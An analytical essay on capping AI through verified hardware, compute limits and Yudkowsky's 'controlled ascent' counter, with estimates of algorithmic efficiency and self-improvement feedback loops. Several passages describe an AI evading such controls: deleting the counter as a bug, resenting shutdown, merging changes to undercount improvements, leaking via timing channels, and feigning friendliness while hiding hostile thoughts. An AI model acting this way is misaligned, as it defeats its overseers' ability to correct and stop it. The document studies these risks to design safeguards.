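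Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets a safety specification. An AI could write both the program and its proof, but people would write the proof checker. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker with only 300 lines of code.

Several of the suggested devices are resource caps. One is software with an expiry date, which the hardware enforces with its own clock. Another is a chip that runs only while it keeps receiving cryptographic tokens. A regulator would issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its machines. The regulator could reduce the project's computation by issuing fewer tokens and, if the tokens expired quickly, shut the machines down by issuing no more.

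Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only route to safety. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently clever AI may find it. The logic is right, but the shortest proof may be as long as a list of all the machine's states. Failing to find a proof is therefore only weak evidence that the machine is unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful programs with proofs will not be neural networks, because those are too messy to verify easily. Requiring proof would exclude the AI models companies now sell. A metered chip avoids this problem because the proof is about the chip, not the network running on it.

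Engineers have verified software that does part of this job. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls which other programs get memory and processor time. In August 2026, Proofcraft, a company that works on seL4's proofs, completed a proof that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors prevents one application from learning another's information without permission (Proofcraft, 2026). Together with earlier proofs, this shows that the kernel isolates the applications running on it.

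Two of Proofcraft's results from June 2026 concern processor time. One is a proof that the version of seL4 that lets critical and less critical tasks share a processor works correctly on RISC-V. The other is a verified scheduler that gives each group of programs fixed slices of time. Operators can now change the schedule between phases of operation, whereas earlier security proofs required one schedule for the system's whole lifetime. A kernel like this could enforce a cap on an ordinary processor. However, large AI models do most of their work on separate accelerator chips, and the seL4 proofs do not cover those chips or their internal software.

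The proofs also depend on assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists boot code, handwritten assembly code and the handling of caches among the parts that people have reviewed by hand but not verified. It says that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute". These proofs cover information that passes through the kernel's memory, but not timing channels, in which one program signals to another by varying how long something takes. Sison (2026) reports that earlier tests found processors that could not clear some of their internal state, which made some timing channels impossible to close. A program on such a processor could slowly leak information while every meter showed its resource use within the limits.

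### The gap between the proof and the machine

The most common objection is, roughly, that formal verification is only as good as its model of the world. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software from running. According to one analysis the paper cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

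*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly argues that proving an AI safe within a model of the world only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches the real world closely enough.

This is a serious objection to a proof that a machine will never make harmful DNA, because such a proof would require a model of human biology. It is a weaker objection to a cap. A comment published with *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that the paper attacks the most ambitious versions of the idea, when the proposals also include modest ones such as a remote throttle or an off switch. A throttle can be specified in terms of steps, tokens and a power line alone.

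A throttle is still a physical object, so its owner has to know that the installed chip matches the one described in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip during manufacture. Each use of a rare instruction charges the capacitor a little, and once it is full it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's intended logic would not cover the capacitor, because it is not part of that logic. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* concludes that any guarantee about a real machine needs intensive and continuous physical inspection. Such inspection would be expensive but conceivable for a cap on a few machines in one building.

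### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the effort required for verification was a strong practical argument against all of this. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that verifying seL4 had taken gargantuan effort. The effort required fell sharply in 2026. Researchers from Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

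EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover only 239 particular ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of one kind of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the question is whether each program exits normally without crashing. A program that exits normally has halted, so nobody can answer this question for all programs, though an AI can now often answer it for a particular one.

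*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents verified security properties of the software behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor that people have to trust. The proof checker would reject a proof that contained an error, but it could accept a valid proof made worthless by an error in those 26,000 lines. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) accepts that AI has brought verification into the mainstream, but warns that verified systems still have bugs and that people mean very different things by "verified".

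Another very long machine-checked proof came from pure mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already examined the short statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement. Several separately written programs then checked the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of them accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

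The checkers also worked from an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. Operators would need the same precaution if they asked a capped AI to write the proof that its own cap holds. They could then use the proof without trusting the AI, provided people had written the specification and the checker. The AI could still exploit anything the specification left out.

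The earlier program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis will therefore never halt by itself. Proving this took 17 million lines, while a step counter could have stopped the program at any time. But because the proof is about numbers, it doesn't depend on an accurate description of hardware, as any proof about a step counter does.

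## How an AI can improve on fixed hardware

Better software lets an AI do more with the same chips, and a meter that counts operations would show no change. In 2001, Yudkowsky believed that software was the main constraint on AI. If he was right, a hardware cap restricts the less important input.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Under a constant cap, effective compute grows exactly as fast as algorithmic efficiency does. If efficiency doubles every d months, then after t months the same hardware provides

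2^(t/d)

times the effective compute it provided at the start. Over 24 months that is 8 times if d is 8 months, and about 116 times if d is 3.5 months.

Researchers usually measure efficiency indirectly. They choose a level of performance, work out how much compute successive models needed to reach it, and attribute the decrease to better algorithms. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months.

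Cunningham and colleagues also collect broader estimates. Three cover only pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that pretraining efficiency triples every year. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that it grows 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Two more estimates include the later stages of training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated 3.5-fold a year in 2025, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated tenfold in February 2026. The last column of the table shows how many chips an operator who starts with 1,000 could still allow after two years to hold effective compute constant.

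| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | Doubling time | Effective compute after 24 months under a fixed cap | Chips left after 24 months if effective compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 20 months | 2.3 times | 444 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 times | 9 months | 6 times | 160 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3 times | 7.6 months | 9 times | 111 |
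| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5 times | 6.6 months | 12 times | 82 |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 times | 3.6 months | 100 times | 10 |

The newest estimate is also the fastest, but companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, so its inputs are uncertain.

These figures describe training, but a cap may apply mainly to running a finished model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an informal analysis in which the cost of running a language model of a given ability halved about every 3.6 months from November 2021. Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months for both training and running. Other software has improved at very different rates. The efficiency of training a program to play the video game Dota doubled every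 25 days for a while, but nearly half the families of algorithms in a survey of computer science barely improved over several decades.

To offset gains with a doubling time of eight months, the operator has to remove about 8 per cent of the remaining chips every month. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it is 18 per cent. Researchers can only estimate the rate afterwards, so the operator has to act without knowing it, and progress may not be smooth. Forethought reports that a single new way of prompting or fine-tuning a finished model often gives more than a fivefold gain in a particular domain, and occasionally a hundredfold one. At 8 per cent a month, the operator would need about a year and a half to offset one fivefold gain.

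### Whether efficiency keeps rising when hardware does not

All these estimates come from a period when developers had more hardware every year. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Some of the measured progress may have depended on that growth, in which case a capped AI would improve more slowly than the table suggests.

The difference Gundlach and colleagues found between large and small models supports this. Many improvements help only when a developer has a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the point with an extreme case. Economists usually assume that capability equals A × T, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose it is instead

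capability = min(A, T) × T

so that algorithms help only up to the level that the hardware can exploit. Let T stay at 10 while A rises from 10 to 1,000. By the usual formula, capability rises a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000. By the extreme one it stays at 100, however good the algorithms become. If the real world were like this, Rogers's cap would hold without any tightening.

Another possible explanation for the same data is that researchers found methods that suit large computers because they had large computers and no reason to look for anything else. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed machine would look for methods that suit that machine, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. We can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because the supply of compute never stopped growing. I expect both are partly right, and an operator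 cannot safely assume the extreme case.

### The software feedback loop

Efficiency could rise faster once AI does the research. Each gain lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, which then find further gains. This software feedback loop needs no new chips. Whether it speeds up or fades depends on how quickly the remaining improvements become harder to find.

Forethought explains this with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write eighteen. Each doubling takes longer than the last because the number of papers needed triples while the number of AIs only doubles.

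If the number of papers needed rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then just over 1.1. This endless series adds up to eight months, so in theory the AI would improve without limit within that time. In practice, the loop would slow as the software approached the best the hardware can support.

Forethought summarises the balance in one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. (It counts a gain in ability as a doubling if it adds as much intellectual output as doubling efficiency would.) When AIs do all the research on fixed hardware, each doubling takes

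2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next ones take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, yet the AI still becomes about thirty times as efficient in under a year. Even a fading loop could therefore defeat a cap that the operators had planned to leave unchanged for a year.

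To estimate r, Epoch AI compared the growth in efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. Its central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Forethought adds an allowance for gains that these measurements miss and arrives at 1 to 4 for AI software today. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for constant hardware, because researchers would no longer get more compute for experiments. This reduction is a judgement, and the resulting range includes values both below and above 1.

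The loop must end eventually, but probably not soon. Forethought sees no reason why the ceiling should lie just above the first AI that can do all AI research, since training that AI will probably have taken far more compute than a human brain uses while growing up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates a 100,000-fold gap between language models and people, which would take nearly 17 doublings to close. That is about eleven years at eight months per doubling, or under five years at 3.5 months.

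The brain's efficiency may not be the limit either. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) drew on interviews about how far efficiency could rise beyond that level, but one author later called the resulting estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that a much wider range would be fair. An operator has no good basis for expecting efficiency gains to run out while the cap is in force.

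### The compute bottleneck

The strongest reason to think a cap could stop the loop is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use the capped hardware. A million AI researchers sharing one small cluster might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

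F is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Take equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. The formula simplifies to

F = 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L)

If K and L both start at 1, output is 1. As L grows without limit, 1/L approaches zero and output approaches 2, so unlimited AI researchers would only double research output. The table shows output for other amounts of labour, with compute fixed.

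| Research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

If the elasticity of substitution is 1 or more, adding labour can raise output without limit. Below 1, output has an upper bound, but it can be very high. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.9, unlimited labour would raise output 512 times. The bound also limits the pace of research, not the total improvement, so even at an elasticity of 0.5 the AI would keep finding improvements.

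In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that if the elasticity is above 1, the feedback loop can run away under the same condition as in Forethought's model, with r above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the loop runs away only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a fixed human staff, which they consider fairly implausible.

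Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If compute can replace researchers easily, the companies should have responded by buying much more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu found that they had, and estimated an elasticity of 2.58. If that estimate is right, a cap on compute would not bound research output.

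But experiments on leading models need more compute as the models get bigger. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted for the size of each company's models, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, which looks like switching to a cheaper input if one counts operations, but like paying more for something indispensable if one counts experiments.

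The data are too weak to show which of them is right. There are only 27 observations, the staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used one third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

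Forethought gives several reasons why the need to run experiments might not slow an AI's progress. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs at a given level of ability, so fixed hardware can run more of them. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could also find bugs before a run, choose more informative experiments and stop failing ones early.

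### How much an AI learns from each experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested that last possibility in October 2026 on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or defending a model against hostile prompts. An AI model or a human expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two on each problem, and the AI models were compared with the best human attempt.

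Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into an existing forecasting model, a substitution they call naive. The model's probability that better experimental judgement alone would sustain a runaway loop rose from 51 to 88 per cent.

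This is good evidence that better thinking can replace some compute, which an elasticity of zero would rule out. It is weaker evidence about large experiments, because every problem fitted on one chip and gave quick, easily checked results. Newer models reach a given result much sooner, but the models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, have doubled at a steady rate of about once every 14.6 months.

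The test also leaves out the computing a model uses to think. The 40 hours cover only the experiments, and a model could think for any length of time within the five days allowed for each attempt. A capped AI would have to think on the same limited hardware it uses for experiments, so its advantage would be smaller than 2.3.

AI did less well in a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first savings cheaply, but that progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents seemed to exhaust the easy improvements and then struggle to find others.

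### When the loop sustains itself

Two models published in 2026 combine these forces into a single threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics:

R = (gain × share that gets through) ÷ hardening

The gain is how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. Only part of that gain gets through testing and review into the next system. Hardening is how much harder further progress becomes. Suppose an improvement raises research productivity by 30 per cent, half of that gets through, and further progress becomes 10 per cent harder. R is then 0.30 × 0.5 / 0.10 = 1.5, and each improvement leads to a larger one. If only a quarter gets through, R is 0.75 and successive improvements shrink towards zero.

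In the basic version of the model, extra compute speeds up progress without changing R. A hardware cap would therefore slow a runaway loop but not make it fade out. The cap would lower R if it left the AI too little compute to test its ideas, because fewer improvements would then get through. Human review could lower R in the same way.

The time needed to build each new system also limits the loop. However fast the research goes, the extra progress can grow by a factor of at most R in each development cycle. With R at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, that is at most 2.25 times a year. Burtsev also shows that R falls below 1 again as an approach to AI nears its limits, although a new approach could raise it. Another of Burtsev's results is that R can pass 1 well before progress looks unusual, so an operator who watches for a sudden acceleration may not get enough warning to tighten the cap.

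Burtsev does not estimate R for today's AI, but Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate a similar quantity. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past data, each doubling of training compute added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency adds the same. They also assume that efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, since both have roughly tripled every year. For the loop to sustain itself on fixed inputs, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

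The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, while in early 2025 the effect had been close to nothing. The index rose 16 points over roughly that period, so each point added about 9 per cent to productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But they expect the effect of each point to keep growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

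They add that a loop could cross the threshold and then stall. If AI can improve only one of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, even cutting that process's compute to zero only halves the total. Some components are also near their limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. A capped AI might therefore improve in spurts, which would be harder to offset than a steady rise.

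### Acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from Anthropic, which already uses AI for much of its research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

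METR based this mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

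Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, and says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

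Anthropic's hardware was growing throughout, so the assessment does not show how fast an AI would improve under a cap. A rough estimate assumes that training compute normally grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 13.5-fold, and that scores rise in proportion to the number of times effective compute doubles. For scores to rise 1.4 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow about 38-fold a year. If training compute still grew 4.5-fold, efficiency would have to grow about 8.5-fold, which is close to Ho's estimate of ten. For scores to rise twice as fast, efficiency would have to grow about fortyfold. To hold effective compute constant, an operator who began with 1,000 chips would have to cut them to about 118 within a year in the slower case, and to about 25 in the faster one.

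## The Singularity Institute's plan for slowing self-improvement

Operators who remove chips to offset better software must rely on a growth rate they can only estimate afterwards. In June 2001 the Singularity Institute proposed having a program count the improvements directly, with the AI making no more until its programmers had caught up. Yudkowsky called this temporary delay a "controlled ascent" and described it in a few pages of *Creating Friendly AI*. The Institute used "Friendly", capitalized, to mean an AI that aims to benefit people and keeps that aim as it changes.

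### A takeoff can start before the AI is safe

In Yudkowsky's account, the point at which a hard takeoff becomes possible depends on the system's computing power and its skill at rewriting its own source code. Neither depends on how much work the programmers have done on its goals, so a project could reach that point with the goals half finished.

He thought slow progress in AI research would make this worse, because the later researchers succeed, the more powerful their computers will be. A clumsy first AI may need a huge machine to work at all, and once it learns to rewrite itself efficiently, it would have all that hardware to use. The takeoff would then begin when the AI was less intelligent, go faster and reach a higher level of intelligence.

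Yudkowsky's example of an unprotected project was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that created and revised its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought Lenat took a real though tiny risk by switching it on, because nobody had run such a system before. The only safeguard was that a hard takeoff turned out to be impossible. Manhattan Project physicists took the risk of igniting the atmosphere seriously enough to calculate it, and allegedly put it at three in a million. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered Eurisko a risk at all.

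### Leitl's demand for proof

Eugene Leitl had pressed Yudkowsky about uncontrolled growth nine months earlier, two weeks before Rogers proposed his cap. They were arguing about Yudkowsky's hope that a benevolent superintelligence would act as a kind of operating system for the world. In a message headed *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, Leitl (2000) asked how anyone could predict the growth of the AI's core over many orders of magnitude. He wanted a guarantee that it would obey given constraints at every step, even though nobody knew what it would finally look like. He told Yudkowsky to prove this without relying on "nebulous goals", and asked how one piece of code could formally predict what another would do in all circumstances.

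Yudkowsky replied the same day that he did not propose to predict the core's growth, or to make formal predictions of any kind. He wrote that he couldn't predict the molecular behaviour of a skyscraper either, but he could tell a skyscraper from a hut. He would build the AI in the middle of "friendly space", the region of possible minds that people would call friendly, so that arguments about borderline cases would not matter.

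Leitl was asking for more than a builder needs, since a builder has to understand only one program. But the skyscraper is a poor comparison because it does not redesign itself. An AI that starts in the middle of friendly space could leave it after enough rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of spoiling the AI's goals, the chance that at least one of 50,000 rewrites does so is about 5 per cent. If the chance per rewrite is one in ten thousand, the total is over 99 per cent. An engineer can't tell by common sense which of these rates applies. Stopping at intervals to inspect the AI would at least give programmers a chance to find the damage before the AI builds on it.

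### The improvements counter

Yudkowsky designed the counter for a primitive self-improving program like Eurisko. It adds one to a total whenever the program creates or improves a heuristic, successfully adjusts a parameter or makes a discovery. He assumed the program would make about 1,000 such improvements on an average day. In the simplest version, if the counter recorded 50,000 within 24 hours, it would page the programmers, save the program's state and shut the program down.

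He then described a more flexible version, which counts improvements since a person last approved the system. A programmer presses a button or types a command to approve everything up to, say, half an hour ago. He also came to think an immediate shutdown was too extreme. At 50,000 improvements, the AI should stop trying to improve itself but stay on, and shut down only if the total still reaches 51,000. The gap allows for learning that continues automatically. The table includes an optional early alert and a last backup, which he added for somewhat more advanced systems.

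| Unreviewed improvements | What happens | Time taken at 1,000 a day | Time taken at 1 million an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers get an early alert | 10 days | 36 seconds |
| 50,000 | The AI stops pursuing self-improvement | 50 days | 3 minutes |
| 51,000 | The AI saves its state and shuts down | 51 days | 3 minutes 3.6 seconds |
| 51,050 | Separate emergency code shuts it down | 51 days 1 hour | 3 minutes 3.8 seconds |

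A million improvements an hour is about 278 a second. At that rate the AI passes the first threshold after three minutes, and if it fails to stop, the shutdown follows 3.6 seconds later. If a program checked the total only once an hour, the AI would have made a million improvements by the first check, twenty times the first threshold. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a check after every improvement, which takes almost no computing. The early alert would come only 2 minutes 24 seconds before the first threshold, too late for a sleeping programmer to respond, so the slowdown has to be automatic.

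The system would rarely interfere at ordinary speeds. If all the programmers took a two-week holiday, the AI would make about 14,000 improvements, enough to trigger the alert but not the slowdown. If they were watching it make 10,000 an hour and saw no reason for concern, they could keep approving and let it run. Yudkowsky expected almost every alarm to be false, with no takeoff under way. He still thought the counter worthwhile, because nobody should leave a program running overnight and find it unrecognisable in the morning. He recommended it for every self-improving system, whatever its purpose.

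The button is a weak form of review because the counter guarantees only that somebody looked at the system, not that they understood what had changed. At one minute each, a normal day's 1,000 improvements would take a programmer nearly 17 hours to read. Yudkowsky said the button meant roughly that the programmers had been watching and the AI still looked all right half an hour ago.

### What the count misses

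Yudkowsky acknowledged that a simple count would miss a takeoff that came from better improvements rather than more of them. It would also miss an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. He claimed that the counter provided 90 per cent of the possible functionality for 10 per cent of the effort, but he offered no evidence for the 90 per cent.

The omission matters because improvements compound. If each one makes the AI 0.001 per cent more capable, 50,000 of them make it 1.65 times as capable. At 0.01 per cent each, they make it about 148 times as capable. A limit of fifty days' worth of improvements is sensible only if each improvement adds about as much capability as before, which it probably wouldn't in a hard takeoff.

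The total also depends on what the program counts as one improvement. An AI that combines a hundred small changes into a single rewrite lowers the count from a hundred to one, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

### When the AI can find the brake

Yudkowsky considered a counter that triggers a shutdown to be only a quarter of a controlled ascent system. Once the AI is off, it can't help its programmers make it safe to restart. He thought it would be much safer for the AI to keep running, stop improving itself and talk to them.

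A more capable AI might also remove the counter. If nothing in its goals explains why the code is there, it could mistake the code for a bug and delete it. It might also notice that something had shut it down for eight hours and conclude that this was bad for its work. Yudkowsky wrote that once an AI is this capable, safeguards must be cooperative, meaning that the AI's own goals have to give it a reason to keep them.

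For an AI of intermediate ability, he suggested making the first two thresholds goals and keeping the emergency code at 51,050 as a backup. The AI might not know about the backup, but its programmers would have to be able to justify it afterwards. An AI that later found the code should agree that its earlier self was fallible enough to need it.

In his example of how the goals might work, the AI normally assigns further growth a value of +1,000. At 50,000 unreviewed improvements, the value falls to −100, so the AI stops seeking growth and calls the programmers. Past 51,000, it falls to −10,000 and the AI goes into stasis. The lower values apply only to further improvements, so the AI has no reason to undo the ones it has already made.

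The programmers would justify this by telling the AI that too much self-improvement without outside guidance may make it less Friendly. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat the rule as an "ethical injunction", to be kept even when breaking it seems right, because the AI is more likely to be mistaken. Suppose breaking the rule is right in one case out of 1,000 and the AI always recognises that case. If it also wrongly decides to break the rule in 1 per cent of the other cases, only about one in eleven of its decisions to break the rule will be right.

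Unlike a counter, an AI that accepted this reasoning could look for improvements that had built up in parts of itself that nobody had inspected, and report them.

Yudkowsky saw that the slowdown might work only for an AI that didn't need it, because an AI that could work out for itself why it should slow down would probably be mature enough to handle a takeoff at any speed. His solution was that a less mature AI would only need to accept its programmers' request to slow down. It would treat its goals as uncertain guesses about what it ought to want, and its programmers' statements as evidence. If it also believed that it could be wrong, it would have a reason to wait when they asked.

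The plan is coherent on paper, but nobody had tested it because the Institute had not started coding its own AI. The theory of what goals the AI should have was also changing. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) replaced a description of Friendliness he had written less than three years earlier, and joked that the new text had gone out of date in two days.

A slowdown that depends on the AI's goals also fails if those goals have already gone wrong. Yudkowsky expected that a rogue AI with humanlike social reasoning would pretend to be Friendly until it became superintelligent. To help catch it, he suggested a "flight recorder", a tamper-proof device that records every input to the nearest clock tick. If the hardware is fully deterministic, programmers can use the recording to reconstruct the AI's exact state at any past moment. They could then search for the point at which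 it decided to hide something, using better tools than they had when it made that decision.

Replaying a stretch of the AI's life during the search takes as much computing as the original did, so a full check of a three-year-old project might take three years. Yudkowsky thought only very well-funded projects could afford this. A version that needs less computing would write a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to permanent storage, but this would work only if the intention to hide something appears in the summary before the AI acts on it.

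### The Bayesian Boundary

Waiting for the programmers helps the AI only if they can tell it something new. Yudkowsky called the point at which the AI understands people well enough to anticipate everything its programmers would say the "Bayesian Boundary". An answer that the AI considered 50 per cent likely gives it one bit of information, while an answer it considered 99.9 per cent likely gives it about 0.0014 bits. Past the boundary, delay adds nothing to the AI's guidance, so it should act on whatever the programmers would have said for good reasons, whether or not they say it.

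An AI might mistakenly believe that it had crossed the boundary. Yudkowsky thought it would be as likely to underestimate its own intelligence as to overestimate it, and that an instruction to wait and be sure would leave enough margin. But overestimation is much more serious, because the AI may stop listening when its programmers still have corrections to make, whereas underestimation only makes it wait longer than necessary.

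The argument also covers only what the AI learns from people. During a delay, people can learn about the AI and may decide that it should go no further. Yudkowsky described a later point at which no feasible test would be expected to reveal a remaining catastrophic error. After that, the programmers would gain little by waiting. This is a much stronger condition than the AI being able to predict what the programmers will say. Neither condition would satisfy Rogers, because people would still need time to move off the Earth.

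Yudkowsky thought that probably no sound goal system could justify a permanent delay, or a series of temporary delays that the AI decided were just an excuse for loss of nerve. Controlled ascent would therefore have to end, and how long it could last would depend partly on how the public reacted. He wrote that he too would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" while it lasted.

### Why the Institute did not rely on force

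A resource cap works whether or not the AI agrees with it, as long as the operators keep control of the hardware. Yudkowsky did not want to depend on the operators keeping control. He wanted AI designers to make what he called "conservative" assumptions, meaning cautious in the way an engineer is cautious. When planning a toll bridge, a cautious revenue forecaster assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks.

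| Subject | Conservative forecast | Conservative design assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | It is slow and needs human help | It is rapid and the AI directs it |
| Takeoff | It lasts months or years | It lasts hours or weeks |
| Balance of power | The AI has to cooperate with people | The AI has its own advanced nanotechnology |
| Serious errors | Someone can pull the plug | The first version must make no unrecoverable error |
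| Hardware | It is reliable | It is faulty, or spread over untrusted machines on the internet |
| The AI's thinking | People can observe it | The AI could probably hide hostile thoughts |

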